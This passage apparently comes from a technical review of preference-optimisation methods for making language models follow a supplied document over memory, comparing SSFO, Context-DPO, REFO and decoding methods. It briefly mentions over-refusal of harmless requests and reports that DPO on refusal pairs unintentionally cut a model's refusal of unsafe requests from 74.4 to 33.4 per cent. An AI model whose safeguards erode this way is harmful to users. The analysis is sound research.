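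Their explanation uses the vectors with which a model scores its next token (a word or part of a word). Write $W_z$ for the vector of token $z$. For one training pair whose answers are one token each, they prove that the log-probability of any other token $z$ changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid x)=a\,\big[\langle W_z,\;W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}\rangle+c\,\big]$$

where $a$ is positive and $c$ is the same for every $z$. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors point the same way. A token therefore gains most if it resembles the preferred token minus the negative.

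Subtracting one vector from another can remove the part of the meaning that matters. If each vector were a single number, with "Yes" at 1, "Maybe" at 0, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2, then "No" minus "Never" would be +1, and the token that best matches this direction would be "Yes". Real vectors have thousands of coordinates, but they also encode meaning partly as direction, and the vectors for "No" and "Never" share much of their direction.

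The same thing happened in a more realistic case, when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama 3 8B Instruct to refuse unsafe requests. They sampled pairs of replies from the model and preferred refusals over compliance. The model was already fairly cautious, so for more than 70 per cent of the prompts both replies were refusals. DPO reduced its refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4 to 33.4 per cent.

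For answers of ordinary length, they derived a score for how similar a pair is from the model's point of view, the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES). If $H(y)$ is the sum of the internal vectors that the model produces while reading answer $y$, then

$$\text{CHES}=\langle H(y_w),H(y_l)\rangle-\lVert H(y_w)\rVert^2$$

They ranked the pairs in a general preference dataset by this score and ran DPO on groups of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. Preferred answers lost more probability in groups with higher scores and gained probability in groups with low scores. The number of characters that differed between the two answers in a pair did not predict this loss. In the refusal experiment, training on only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores prevented the damage and raised the refusal rate.

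Tang and colleagues want the two answers in a pair to match in style, but the more alike two answers are, the more likely both are to lose probability. SSFO pairs in which both answers recommend a microfibre cloth look rather like pairs of two refusals. Training on them could move probability to a third answer that appears in neither response. Computing CHES scores for SSFO's 800 or so pairs would take only one pass through the data and would show which pairs are riskiest.

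*Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) gives a different account, which it calls the squeezing effect. Lowering the probability of an answer that is already very unlikely frees almost no probability, but it also makes most other answers less likely, and the probability they lose goes to the output that was most likely to begin with. On this account, DPO is safer when the negatives are sampled from the model itself, because those answers are less unlikely. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) reports a related effect. In its experiment, the preferred answers became more likely and the negatives less likely, as intended, but another output that had been likely before DPO also became more likely, although it had not been marked as preferred.

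SSFO's negatives only partly meet the condition for safety, because the model samples them without the passage and they may be much less likely with it in the prompt. If the squeezing account is right, the probability taken from them goes to whichever response was already most likely with the passage in the prompt. For most questions that is the document-based answer, but where the model still tends to answer from memory despite the passage, it could be another wording of the from-memory answer.

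Razin and colleagues dispute that squeezing explains displacement. They prove that in the simplified model used to derive squeezing, where the internal representation of the prompt stays fixed, the preferred answer never loses probability, because the upward push on it always offsets the downward one. Displacement therefore requires the representations to change. In both accounts, nothing in DPO directs the displaced probability toward good answers, so whether displacement helps or harms depends on the preference pairs and the starting model.

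### The argument that it moves to the document

Tang and colleagues argue that in their setting the lost probability moves to better answers. A preferred answer may mix remembered claims with claims from the passage, so making it somewhat less likely does little harm. If the remembered claims lose probability, the model becomes more faithful to the passage than the answers it was trained on. This would explain how a model can improve on its own answers by training on them.

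They take over the single-token result from Razin and colleagues and write it, with the passage $c$ in the prompt, as

$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\pi_\theta(z\mid c,q)\;\propto\;\langle W_z,V\rangle,\qquad V=W_{\text{doc}}-W_{\text{mem}}$$

where $W_{\text{doc}}$ belongs to the token that the model would probably produce from the passage and $W_{\text{mem}}$ to the one that it would probably produce from memory. They then consider which tokens should match the direction $V$:

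- A token from the document should align with $W_{\text{doc}}$ and not with $W_{\text{mem}}$, so its inner product with $V$ should be large.
- A token from memory should align with $W_{\text{mem}}$ and weakly or negatively with $W_{\text{doc}}$, so the product should be small.
- An unrelated token should align strongly with neither, so the product should again be small.

If these alignments hold, document tokens gain at the expense of the rest. Tang and colleagues infer the alignments from the kinds of tokens involved, without proof, and describe them as "expected" or "likely".

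The second half of the first assumption, that document and memory tokens are unaligned, is doubtful. A document-based answer and an answer from memory are usually of the same kind, such as two countries or two dates, and models tend to give words of the same kind similar vectors. If the passage says "South America" and the model's answer from memory is "Europe", the two vectors probably overlap a good deal. Razin and colleagues identify overlap between the preferred and rejected tokens as one of two causes of displacement in one-token answers. If the tokens were unaligned, this cause would be missing, and the fall in the preferred answer would need another explanation.

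The mathematical result is also too narrow for the argument. The original applies to one training pair with one-token answers, and only to tokens other than those two answers, but the document and memory tokens are often the answers themselves. It also contains the constant $c$, which SSFO's version omits. With the constant, the inner products determine the order in which tokens gain, but not which tokens gain. Razin and colleagues extend the result to longer answers, where further terms compare the model's internal states, but they say it is hard to characterise which responses will gain in that case.

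SSFO's example shows why length matters. The preferred answer about the computer screen begins "Based on the passages", and the negative begins "To safely clean". Where the answers first differ, $V$ is the vector for "Based" minus the vector for "To", which is unrelated to screens or cloths.

The document's words can still become more likely while the preferred answer as a whole becomes less likely. In an invented example, an answer has 40 tokens, each with a probability of 0.61, for a total log-probability of about −19.8. Training raises the ten tokens that carry the document's facts to 0.80 and lowers the other thirty to 0.48. The total falls to about −24.3, so the exact answer is nearly 90 times less likely, yet the model is more likely to state each fact from the document. This would be benign displacement. Distinguishing it from the harmful kind requires probabilities for individual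 tokens, because the total for the answer can be the same in both.

### Penalising the negative more heavily

If displacement helps, more of it might help more. Tang and colleagues test this with SSFO-λ, which multiplies the negative's term by a number $\lambda$ greater than one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-\lambda\,m(y_l)\,]\big)\Big]$$

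The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\lambda}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[w_\lambda\big(\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

with $w_\lambda=\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\,[\,m(y_w)-\lambda\,m(y_l)\,])$. They used $\lambda=1.5$ for Llama 3 and Mistral and 1.3 for Qwen2.5.

In the first update, when both movements are zero, a $\lambda$ of 1.5 makes the push against the negative 1.5 times as strong and leaves the push for the preferred answer unchanged. A fall of 1 in the negative's log-probability also offsets a fall of 1.5 in the preferred answer's, compared with 1 under ordinary DPO, so the loss allows more displacement.

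The negative need not end up lower, however, because the push on it is stronger at first but fades sooner. In the opening example, with the preferred answer down by 4, the loss would reach 0.072 once the negative had fallen by 20 instead of 30. If the negative fell by 30, the bracketed term times $\beta$ would be 4.1, and $w_\lambda$ would be about a quarter of its value under ordinary DPO.

DPO's link to RLHF depends on the constant $Z(x)$ cancelling between the two answers, and the unequal weights in SSFO-λ prevent this. SSFO-λ is therefore a practical adjustment to the loss, without DPO's guarantee of optimising the same objective as RLHF.

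The reported effect is modest. When $\lambda$ rose from 1.0 to 1.5, Llama 3 8B's accuracy on MemoTrap, the test with altered proverbs, rose from 76.2 to 78.3 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent before any training. Its accuracy on NQ-Swap rose by 1.2 points. Tang and colleagues sampled the test answers at a temperature of 0.7, so part of these small gains may be chance. Mistral improved from 37.2 to 46.9 per cent on MemoTrap but fell from 86.7 to 85.5 per cent on NQ-Swap. Both models tested on FollowBench scored lower with the heavier penalty than with plain SSFO.

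Even a clear gain from a larger $\lambda$ would not show that displacement caused it, because $\lambda$ also changes the balance of the whole update. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) separates the DPO gradient into its positive and negative halves and finds that the positive half is mostly responsible for moving the model towards its final behaviour on familiar data. The negative half mainly restrains it early on, and later shapes behaviour on data unlike the training set. The paper suggests that this helps DPO to generalise better than supervised fine-tuning. By this account, a heavier negative term could improve results on MemoTrap, which is very different from SSFO's training questions, whether or not the preferred answers lost probability.

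A more direct test would train on the same pairs while preventing the displacement. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) reports that adding a supervised term to reward the preferred answer's own probability largely stops that probability from falling. If SSFO with such a term became just as faithful, displacement would be a by-product of the training. If the gains in faithfulness shrank, Tang and colleagues would have much better evidence that displacement is the mechanism.

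### Measurements inside the trained models

Three groups looked inside their models for signs of a shift towards the document. Tang and colleagues, whose measurement was the closest to their own theory, compared the probabilities of the requested and memorised endings for each MemoTrap prompt before and after training. On average, the requested ending became more likely and the memorised one less likely, while probabilities for the rest of the vocabulary hardly changed. The two changes were negatively correlated across prompts ($r=-0.58$).

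The average changes are better evidence than the correlation. Probabilities sum to one, so when two words hold most of the probability, a gain for one is almost bound to be a loss for the other, whatever the cause. If they held all of it, the correlation would be exactly −1. A correlation of −0.58 means that one change accounts for about a third of the variation in the other ($0.58^2\approx 0.34$), so other words must also have gained or lost probability on individual prompts. The model had not trained on proverbs, so the shift shows that the effect extends beyond the kind of question in the training set. MemoTrap's single-word endings are also closer than SSFO's paragraph-length answers to the case that the theory covers. But MemoTrap is weaker evidence about pairs whose answers agree, because its two endings always differ.

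Bi and colleagues examined Context-DPO on 2,000 questions from MQuAKE, a set of multi-step questions that come with an edited fact. A prompt might state that Jared Kushner is a citizen of Canada and ask for the capital of the country where Ivanka Trump's spouse is a citizen. Most tokens in a reply don't indicate whether the model used the document or its memory. Even "United" doesn't if the document-based answer is "United States" and the remembered one is "United Kingdom". Their algorithm therefore goes through the reply, skips tokens common to both answers, and records the model's score for the first token that belongs only to the document-based one.

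Training raised the average score of these key tokens by 16.8 to 21.0, depending on the model. Bi and colleagues call the scores logits, which are normally raw values, but label them as percentages, so the size of the increase is hard to interpret. The other results are clearer, with the key tokens' probabilities shifting from the low end of the range to the high end and the tokens ranking first in the vocabulary more often. The algorithm does not track the remembered answer's tokens, so it cannot show where the extra probability came from.

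Wang and colleagues measured attention instead of output. For each token a model writes, they compute a *lookback ratio*, defined for one attention head as

$$\text{LR}=\frac{A_{\text{context}}}{A_{\text{context}}+A_{\text{generated}}}$$

where $A_{\text{context}}$ is the average attention to a token in the context, and $A_{\text{generated}}$ the average attention to a token that the model has already written. At 0.5, the two kinds of token receive equal attention on average. In one example the context states that the fourth season of *Chicago Fire* has 775 episodes, and the question asks for the number. REFO raised the ratio from 0.45 to 0.75, which means that a context token went from receiving about 0.8 times as much attention as a generated token to receiving three times as much. The average ratio over NQ-Swap also rose.

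A more faithful model should attend more to the context, but higher attention to the context doesn't prove that the model used it. The definition also appears to count the whole input as context, in which case closer attention to the question would raise the ratio too.

Wang and colleagues built the ratio into the loss. They average it over all layers, heads and tokens of a preferred answer, divide by the dataset average, raise the quotient to a power $k$, and multiply $\beta$ by the result. They set $k$ to 3 for Llama and Mistral and to 7 for Qwen. If a pair's ratio is 20 per cent above average, its $\beta$ is multiplied by 1.7 when $k=3$ and by 3.6 when $k=7$. If the ratio is 20 per cent below average, the factors are 0.5 and 0.2. So early in training, the model learns mostly from answers written with close attention to the passage.

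This version, Att-REFO, improved faster in the first rounds but only sometimes finished ahead of plain REFO. On NQ-Swap, it scored 87.6 per cent with Qwen, compared with 84.8 for plain REFO, but 88.2 with Llama, compared with 90.1. On MemoTrap with Mistral, it scored 42.7, compared with 54.8. Attention seems more useful for identifying which pairs help most early in training than for predicting how faithful the model will become.

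### Suppressing an answer or erasing the knowledge

All three groups took their measurements with a passage, an edited fact or an explicit instruction in the prompt. The results show that a trained model is less likely to answer from memory when it has something else to follow, but not whether it has retained its earlier knowledge.

The loss directly affects only the first of these, because it doesn't include $\pi_\theta(y_l\mid q)$, the probability of the closed-book answer without the passage. Ideally the model would learn to prefer the passage when there is one and otherwise answer as before. But the loss doesn't reward answering as before when there is no passage, and the reference model doesn't keep the model doing so either, because the loss compares the two models only on prompts that include a passage.

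A change to the weights for one prompt can alter the answers to another. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, sets out a formula for this effect. After one small training step on prompt $x$, the change in the model's predictions for another prompt $x'$ is approximately

$$\Delta\log\pi(\cdot\mid x')\approx-\eta\,\mathcal{A}(x')\,\mathcal{K}(x',x)\,\mathcal{G}(x,y)$$

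Here $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\mathcal{G}$ is the push that the loss applies to the outputs for the training prompt. $\mathcal{A}$ keeps the probabilities for $x'$ adding up to one. The important factor is $\mathcal{K}$, which measures how similarly the outputs for the two prompts depend on the weights. If it were zero, training on one prompt would not change the outputs for the other. As written, the formula covers only the first token of a reply.

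For faithfulness training, $x$ is the passage with the question and $x'$ is the question alone. Both inputs contain the question, and a model probably uses some of the same weights to recall a fact with or without the passage, so $\mathcal{K}$ is unlikely to be zero. Penalising "Tolkien" after a passage that names another author could therefore make "Tolkien" somewhat less likely when there is no passage. The formula does not give the size of this drop, because the passage also changes the model's internal state, perhaps enough that training on $x$ has little effect on answers to $x'$. A low learning rate and few updates limit the effect either way, and SSFO uses both. REFO trains for longer and at a higher learning rate, but it changes far fewer weights.

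Only a test without a document can detect whether the penalty has spread to the model's closed-book answers. The most sensitive test would use the training questions, since the loss penalised the model's closed-book answers to them. Suppose that before training, one of these answers had a log-probability of −12 without the passage and −30 with it. If training lowers the log-probability to −60 with the passage but leaves it near −12 without, the model has learned to set the answer aside when it has a document. If the log-probability without the passage falls to −25, the penalty has spread. Tang and colleagues tracked the probabilities of both answers with the passage in the prompt, and repeating the measurement without it would need no new data.

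A fall in closed-book accuracy would not prove that the model had lost the knowledge. Training may instead have made it more likely to reply "I don't know", or so accustomed to having a passage that it handles questions without one badly. In those cases, rewording the question, using a multiple-choice format or training the model a little further might recover the answer, but none of these would recover erased knowledge. Published closed-book tests are less fine-grained than this. Bi and colleagues, for instance, tested Context-DPO's models on TruthfulQA without any document and found little change, but that benchmark covers popular misconceptions, not the facts that the training had penalised.

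## Measured gains in following the document

Context-DPO, SSFO and REFO all report that their models follow documents more closely after training. The gains range from almost nothing to 50 percentage points, depending on the model, the questions and the scoring method.

### Context-DPO on altered facts

Bi and colleagues tested four chat models on ConFiQA, their benchmark of counterfactual passages. Each cell below gives three document-based rates, in per cent, for the model before Context-DPO, the same model with the better of two prompts, and the model after Context-DPO. The prompt presents the passage as somebody's opinion, asks what that person would answer, and tells the model to go by the passage.

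| Model | Single fact | Multi-hop | Multi-conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 61.5 / 77.3 / 92.3 | 45.4 / 52.0 / 54.3 | 38.8 / 50.7 / 52.7 |
| Llama 3 8B instruct | 35.8 / 32.7 / 69.7 | 30.6 / 24.0 / 54.6 | 21.7 / 13.0 / 48.9 |
| Mistral 7B instruct | 39.3 / 60.3 / 78.6 | 21.7 / 33.0 / 48.7 | 14.1 / 26.7 / 46.7 |
| Qwen2 7B instruct | 24.0 / 58.0 / 74.3 | 21.7 / 43.3 / 61.2 | 10.0 / 31.0 / 54.9 |

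Training beat the prompt in every comparison, but by very different amounts. On the two harder sets, the prompt alone brought Llama 2 within about two points of the trained model. With Llama 3, the prompt made results worse, and only training helped.

After training, from-memory answers to single-fact questions fell from 26–44 per cent to 3–13 per cent. Answers to questions that need several facts were harder to fix. The share of Llama 2's responses to these questions that counted as neither document-based nor from memory rose from 28 to 34 per cent. Some responses that stopped relying on memory therefore still didn't reach the passage's answer, perhaps because the model failed to follow the chain of facts.

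The abstract advertises improvements of "35% to 280%". These figures are averages of relative gains over the three sets. For Qwen2, the calculation is

$$\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{74.3-24.0}{24.0}+\frac{61.2-21.7}{21.7}+\frac{54.9-10.0}{10.0}\right)\approx 2.80$$

The last term alone is 4.49, because Qwen2 started at only 10 per cent on the multi-conflict set. In percentage points, the average gain is 45 for Qwen2 and 18 for Llama 2, a much narrower range than the relative gains of 280 and 35 per cent.

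The same calculation gives about 99 per cent for Llama 3 8B, but the paper's introduction gives 78 per cent. The results section instead attributes the 78 per cent figure to Llama 2 13B, which has no row in the results table. Llama 3's gain on the multi-hop set alone is 78.4 per cent, so the figure may have been taken from that column by mistake. The discrepancy does not affect the range of 35 to 280 per cent, which Bi and colleagues keep in the abstract published at the ACL conference in 2025.

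ConFiQA's training pairs and test questions use the same 41 relations and the same kind of edited passage, so Natural Questions with swapped answers is a better check on whether following the document transfers to other data. Averaged over the four models, the share of Natural Questions responses containing the substitute answer was 55 per cent before training, 84 per cent with the opinion prompt and 94 per cent after Context-DPO. The prompt alone achieved about three quarters of the gain.

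This second test counts a response that names both answers towards both figures. Before training, Llama 3 gave the substitute answer from the passage in 60.7 per cent of responses and the original answer from memory in 69.5 per cent. These add up to 130 per cent, so at least 30 per cent of responses contained both. After training, the figures were 98.4 and 8.5 per cent. Much of the change for this model was that it stopped adding the remembered answer to the one in the passage.

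Shorter replies could account for part of that change. Exact match on the single-fact questions, which requires the whole response to equal the answer, rose from 0.5 to 64.7 per cent for Llama 2. The trained model had evidently begun to reply with only a name, so its replies could not include a second answer. The opinion prompt had a similar effect, raising exact match to 54.7 per cent.

Bi and colleagues also tested their models on MQuAKE, the set of multi-step questions with an edited fact in the prompt. With five worked examples in the prompt, the models answered 58 to 75 per cent of questions in line with the edit before training and 80 to 83 per cent after.

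### How strong was the fine-tuning baseline?

To test whether the rejected answers matter, Bi and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on the preferred answers alone. The document-based rate changed by no more than about two points on any set. Llama 3's rate on single facts, for instance, rose from 35.8 to 36.9 per cent. They conclude that models learn the general habit of following the document from comparing two answers, but not from ordinary fine-tuning.

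Such a small change is surprising because the training answers came from the same benchmark they tested the model on. Longpre and colleagues had almost eliminated memorised answers by fine-tuning on swapped passages, although they used older models. A learning rate that was too low or a run that was too short would produce the same result as a real weakness of fine-tuning. Comparing several settings would show whether the cause was the training setup or fine-tuning itself.

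Si, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Large Language Models to Maintain Contextual Faithfulness*, obtained a much stronger baseline. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on 10,000 synthetic questions with passages, some true and some counterfactual. The model's accuracy on ConFiQA rose from 58.2 to 70.3 per cent, while a Context-DPO version of the same model scored 72.9. For Qwen2.5 7B, fine-tuning reached 69.8 and Context-DPO 70.6. The two methods used different training questions, so these results don't isolate the effect of the loss, but they make it doubtful that DPO has a large advantage over fine-tuning.

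Si and colleagues' retest also found that Context-DPO lowered accuracy on FaithEval, a benchmark in which the model answers a multiple-choice question from a passage that contradicts common knowledge. Accuracy fell from 52.0 to 37.5 per cent for Llama 3 and from 56.1 to 45.7 per cent for Qwen2.5. Fine-tuning lowered it too, to 43.0 and 50.3 per cent. Si and colleagues argue that methods designed for one type of task do not carry over to others. Scoring relies on keywords in the reply, so a model that has learned to answer with a name or a sentence may lose marks for format as well as for ignoring the passage.

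Si and colleagues' own method, CANOE, avoids that loss. It uses reinforcement learning to reward correct short answers, and long answers from which the model can recover the correct short one. Trained this way, Llama 3 scored 80.9 per cent on ConFiQA and 74.6 on FaithEval. The training set mixes straightforward, multi-hop, jumbled and counterfactual passages, and removing any of the last three lowered the results. A wider mix of passages might help DPO too.

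### SSFO and REFO against decoding methods

Researchers can also increase reliance on a document while the model generates, without changing its weights. Context-aware decoding (CAD) computes a score for each possible next token twice, once with the document and once without, and combines the two:

$$s=(1+\alpha)\,s_{\text{with}}-\alpha\,s_{\text{without}}$$

Suppose that $\alpha=1$ and that the document's answer scores 5 with the document and 3 without, while the remembered answer scores 6 and 8. The combined scores are $2 \times 5 - 3 = 7$ for the document's answer and $2 \times 6 - 8 = 4$ for the remembered one, so the document's answer wins. CAD applies this penalty at every token it generates, whereas SSFO penalises from-memory answers only during training. CAD therefore needs two passes through the model, and Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) measured exactly double the response time with Qwen3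 14B in *SFAD*.

DeCoRe works similarly but makes its second pass with the document present and the retrieval heads switched off. It applies a stronger correction when the model is uncertain. RHIO also switches off retrieval heads, but does so to produce negative examples.

Tang and colleagues compared SSFO with both decoding methods and with other trained models. Wang and colleagues compared REFO with DeCoRe and with other trained models, but not with CAD. In each cell, the first number is the span-match score on NQ-Swap, which contains passages with swapped answers, and the second is the score on MemoTrap, which contains altered proverbs.

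| Method | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 73.5 / 73.6 | 79.4 / 54.2 | 67.8 / 34.3 |
| CAD | 74.8 / 74.7 | 79.8 / 63.1 | 75.3 / 22.6 |
| DeCoRe | 80.5 / 74.4 | 81.9 / 54.6 | 78.2 / 30.7 |
| Context-DPO | 82.8 / 72.9 | 82.1 / 55.3 | 79.6 / 33.2 |
| SSFO | 81.2 / 76.3 | 84.2 / 57.7 | 86.7 / 37.2 |
| REFO | 90.1 / 80.2 | 84.8 / 58.7 | 87.8 / 54.8 |

SSFO raised scores on NQ-Swap by 5 to 19 points. It led other methods less consistently, and Context-DPO scored slightly higher with Llama 3. SSFO beat DeCoRe, which needs no training, by less than a point with Llama 3, about two points with Qwen2.5 and more than eight with Mistral.

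The gains are smaller on MemoTrap, which is less similar to either method's training data. Context-DPO left the scores roughly unchanged, and SSFO added about three points. With Qwen2.5, CAD beat every trained model in the table, but with Mistral it lowered the score by nearly 12 points.

Tang and colleagues also tested on unaltered passages. On NQ-Open, which is ordinary Natural Questions with supporting text, SSFO raised the score from 80.2 to 84.4 per cent for Llama 3, from 82.3 to 83.9 for Qwen2.5 and from 79.1 to 87.5 for Mistral. On SQuAD, where the models already scored between 85 and 90 per cent before SSFO training, it added one to four points. CAD lowered Llama 3's score by about 11 points on NQ-Open and 9 on SQuAD. When the document and the model's memory agree, the correct answer scores well both with and without the document, so subtracting the closed-book scores presumably lowers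 accuracy.

For long answers, Tang and colleagues used GPT-4 to label each reply as faithful, partially faithful or unfaithful, given the passage and the question. On ELI5, a set of questions asking for lay explanations, the share of fully faithful replies rose from 59.8 to 71.4 per cent for Llama 3, from 41.3 to 54.6 for Qwen2.5 and from 52.1 to 80.6 for Mistral. On WikiPassageQA, the share rose by 0.4 points for Llama 3, 10.3 for Qwen2.5 and 4.1 for Mistral. Overlap with the reference answers, measured by ROUGE-L, also rose on ELI5 but fell slightly for Mistral on WikiPassageQA.

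REFO, with its five rounds of training, scored higher on ordinary passages, reaching 92.0 per cent on NQ-Open with Llama 3. It also did well on ConFiQA, although its training data contain no altered passages. Its span-match score on the multi-conflict set rose from 33.7 to 74.0 per cent for Llama 3 and from 27.8 to 69.8 per cent for Mistral. Both results beat Context-DPO, which trains on ConFiQA itself and scored 71.7 and 51.5 per cent.

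For Qwen2.5, the same method raised the multi-conflict score only from 40.2 to 43.2 per cent. Context-DPO reached 47.0, the attention-weighted version of REFO 50.4, and DeCoRe 58.7 without any training. But DeCoRe also lowered Qwen2.5's score on the single-fact questions from 82.7 to 68.8. The experiments don't explain why REFO helped the other two models so much more than Qwen2.5, so anyone applying it to a new model would have to test the result.

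### Model size and language

Tang and colleagues applied SSFO to five sizes of Qwen2.5. The table gives span-match scores before and after training, in per cent.

| Parameters | NQ-Swap | MemoTrap |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 65.8 → 79.7 | 25.4 → 41.1 |
| 3 billion | 76.4 → 82.1 | 47.7 → 59.1 |
| 7 billion | 79.4 → 84.2 | 54.2 → 57.7 |
| 14 billion | 82.2 → 85.0 | 64.1 → 66.5 |
| 72 billion | 81.8 → 87.5 | 67.0 → 67.4 |

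The smallest model gained most on both tests. The 72-billion-parameter model still gained nearly six points on NQ-Swap, but only 0.4 on MemoTrap. On NQ-Swap, the 3-billion-parameter model trained with SSFO scored about the same as the 72-billion-parameter model without that training.

The scores before training mostly rise with model size, whereas Bi and colleagues concluded from ConFiQA that larger and more advanced models are less faithful. Their evidence on size came from comparing Llama 2 at 7 and 13 billion parameters and from comparing different model families, and they called for more experiments. Si and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen2.5 and found no single trend. On FaithEval, accuracy fell steadily from 56.1 per cent at 7 billion parameters to 45.2 per cent at 72 billion. On ConFiQA, it fell, rose and fell again as size increased.

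On swapped Natural Questions, Tang and colleagues found that the score rose by about two points from 7 to 72 billion parameters, while Si and colleagues found that it fell by six points for the same models. The prompts and the scoring therefore matter at least as much as model size in this range. Larger models are better at reading comprehension but have also memorised more, and either effect could be stronger. The steep rise on MemoTrap from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters probably occurs because the smallest models have difficulty following the instruction at all.

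SSFO trains only on English text, but it also improved scores in Spanish and Chinese. Llama 3's score rose from 78.6 to 83.1 per cent on Spanish questions from the XQuAD benchmark, and from 78.8 to 84.9 per cent on DuReader, a Chinese benchmark. Qwen2.5 gained 0.9 points in Spanish and 1.8 in Chinese. Tang and colleagues give Llama 3's Spanish gain as 5.52 points, but that figure is for the variant with the heavier penalty; plain SSFO gained 4.5.

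This transfer does not depend on self-generated answers. Context-DPO, also trained in English, scored 83.0 and 84.4 with Llama 3, almost the same as SSFO. Trust-Align, whose preferred answers are long and full of citations, fell to 20.2 per cent in Spanish and 8.1 in Chinese. A model can therefore score much lower in other languages if its training data teach it an unusual style.

Most of SSFO's average gain came from the first 400 to 500 pairs. Tang and colleagues measured the gain with span match and similar scores, which depend on wording, so part of it could be an early change in how the model phrases its answers.

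### How scoring changes the gain

Three groups scored the same untrained model, Llama 3 8B, on ConFiQA's single-fact questions. Bi and colleagues report 35.8 per cent, Si and colleagues 69.7 and Wang and colleagues 81.9. The prompts may differ, but the scoring rules explain a good part of the gap. For example, Llama 3 replied that J.R.R. Tolkien wrote *The Silmarillion*, "not Hikaru Nakamura". Span match would accept this reply because it contains the document's answer, Hikaru Nakamura, but Bi and colleagues' rules count it as a from-memory answer.

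The measured gain from training also depends on the scoring rule. On these questions, Context-DPO gained 34 points by the strict measure but 8 by span match (from 81.9 to 89.6). Averaged over all three ConFiQA sets, Bi and colleagues measured a gain of 28 points, Wang and colleagues 23, and Si and colleagues 15. All three groups found an improvement, so the effect is real, but the differences between their gains partly reflect different scoring rules.

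Span match's second fault is that a model can pass by copying. Tang and colleagues print an example of this to illustrate SSFO's success. The question is what cultural imperialism is often called, and a sentence in the passage explains that one country uses its "soft power" to reshape the values and outlook of another. The SSFO model repeats nearly the whole sentence in both English and Spanish, and Tang and colleagues label both replies faithful.

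The reply is faithful, but it hardly answers the question. Context-DPO's English reply comes closer, saying that cultural imperialism "is also known as the use of soft power", but it is labelled only "partially" faithful. Its Spanish reply is a fair paraphrase of the passage without the term, and Tang and colleagues mark it as a hallucination. If the reference answer is "soft power", span match passes any reply that copies the sentence, even if the model did not understand the question.

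Si and colleagues trained a model using reinforcement learning with rewards for short answers only, and it learned to copy spans of the context even when the task called for a full reply. GPT-4o's rating of its long answers fell from 64.3 to 23.5. The researchers dropped the automatic faithfulness score for that run because a copied sentence is always supported by the document. Nothing shows that SSFO led to copying on that scale, and its higher ROUGE-L scores on ELI5 suggest it did not, but reporting the length of the replies and the share of text copied word for word would settle the question.

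The comparisons between papers also have faults. SCOPE's MemoTrap score with Llama 3 is 74.26 per cent in Tang and colleagues' table and 10.04 in Wang and colleagues', although the two teams share members and their SCOPE scores on NQ-Swap, NQ-Open and SQuAD match to two decimal places. With Mistral, the two MemoTrap scores are 15.87 and 5.99. Both teams also trained SCOPE on the same data as their own method, whereas its inventors fitted it to each task with human-written references, so these scores are weak evidence of how SCOPE performs when used as its inventors intended.

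The untrained models' scores also match to the second decimal on all four short-answer tests that the two papers share. Yet Tang and colleagues report sampling answers at a temperature of 0.7, and Wang and colleagues at 0.1. Separate runs at different temperatures would almost never agree so closely, so the later paper probably reuses the earlier figures. If it does, some of REFO's advantage may come from less random sampling. Rerunning the baselines at 0.1 would show whether it does.

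### Newer models

The models in these experiments date from 2023 and 2024, and current commercial models already accept a short, confident statement that contradicts their memory nearly every time. The gains measured on Llama 3 8B may be much smaller on a model with a higher starting score, as suggested by the Qwen2.5 results, where MemoTrap gains shrank as the models got larger.

Chen and colleagues come closest to repeating the approach on a newer model. They trained Qwen3 1.7B with DPO on about 36,000 pairs, half of them from ConFiQA. For the other half, they broke answers into single claims and made negatives by replacing a name with another from the passage, distorting a number or reversing a relation. On 200 held-out knowledge conflicts, a version fine-tuned on the new preferred answers still relied heavily on memory, and the versions trained with DPO relied on it less. This result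 is consistent with Bi and colleagues' finding that fine-tuning is weak, but the study did not test self-generated negatives.

They then used the small model to steer Qwen3 14B. When the two models favour different next tokens and the small model is confident, the software raises the large model's scores for the small model's choices. On CLAPNQ, a set of questions with long answers, the automatic support score rose from 59.7 to 90.9, and generation took 22 per cent less time because the small model drafts most of the text. These results are for the combined system, as the larger model had no DPO training. CAD raised the consistency of Qwen3 14B's news summaries with their sources from 72.9 to 84.3, but lowered the model's exact-match score on TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, from 53.9 to 41.4.

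*CTRL-RAG* (2026) uses reinforcement learning instead of direct preference optimisation. It trains two newer models from the Qwen3 family, the larger with 30 billion parameters, and tests them with up to 30 documents in the prompt. *SSFO* lists very long contexts and questions that draw on several documents as open problems for its method.

### Changing the evidence

A model can score higher on ordinary passages without relying on them more. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Better Answers, Weaker Evidence Control*, showed that scores and reliance can move in opposite directions. They studied on-policy distillation, in which a small model writes its own answers and a larger one corrects its predictions token by token. The small model, Qwen3 4B, answered questions about scientific papers using the text of the paper.

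For each test question, Xu and colleagues edited the one passage in the paper that determines the answer, for example by changing a value or reversing a comparison. They updated every other mention of the fact and left the rest of the paper unchanged. Reviewers checked that the edited paper supported only the new answer. The model answered the same question from each version.

Distillation raised accuracy on the original papers from 49.0 to 52.4 per cent but lowered it on the edited papers from 44.5 to 39.2 per cent. Xu and colleagues call the underlying failure *evidence bypass*, in which the model answers correctly from the original and keeps that answer after the evidence has changed. Among the questions that the model got right on the original, the bypass rate rose from 20.1 to 35.8 per cent, or from about 10 to 19 per cent of all questions.

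Bypass grew most on questions where the model, before training and without a document, most strongly favoured the original answer. Distillation added about 5 points of bypass in the quarter of questions where this preference was weakest and about 20 points in the quarter where it was strongest. Rewording the evidence without changing its meaning left the accuracy gain nearly intact, so the model was not simply confused by edited text.

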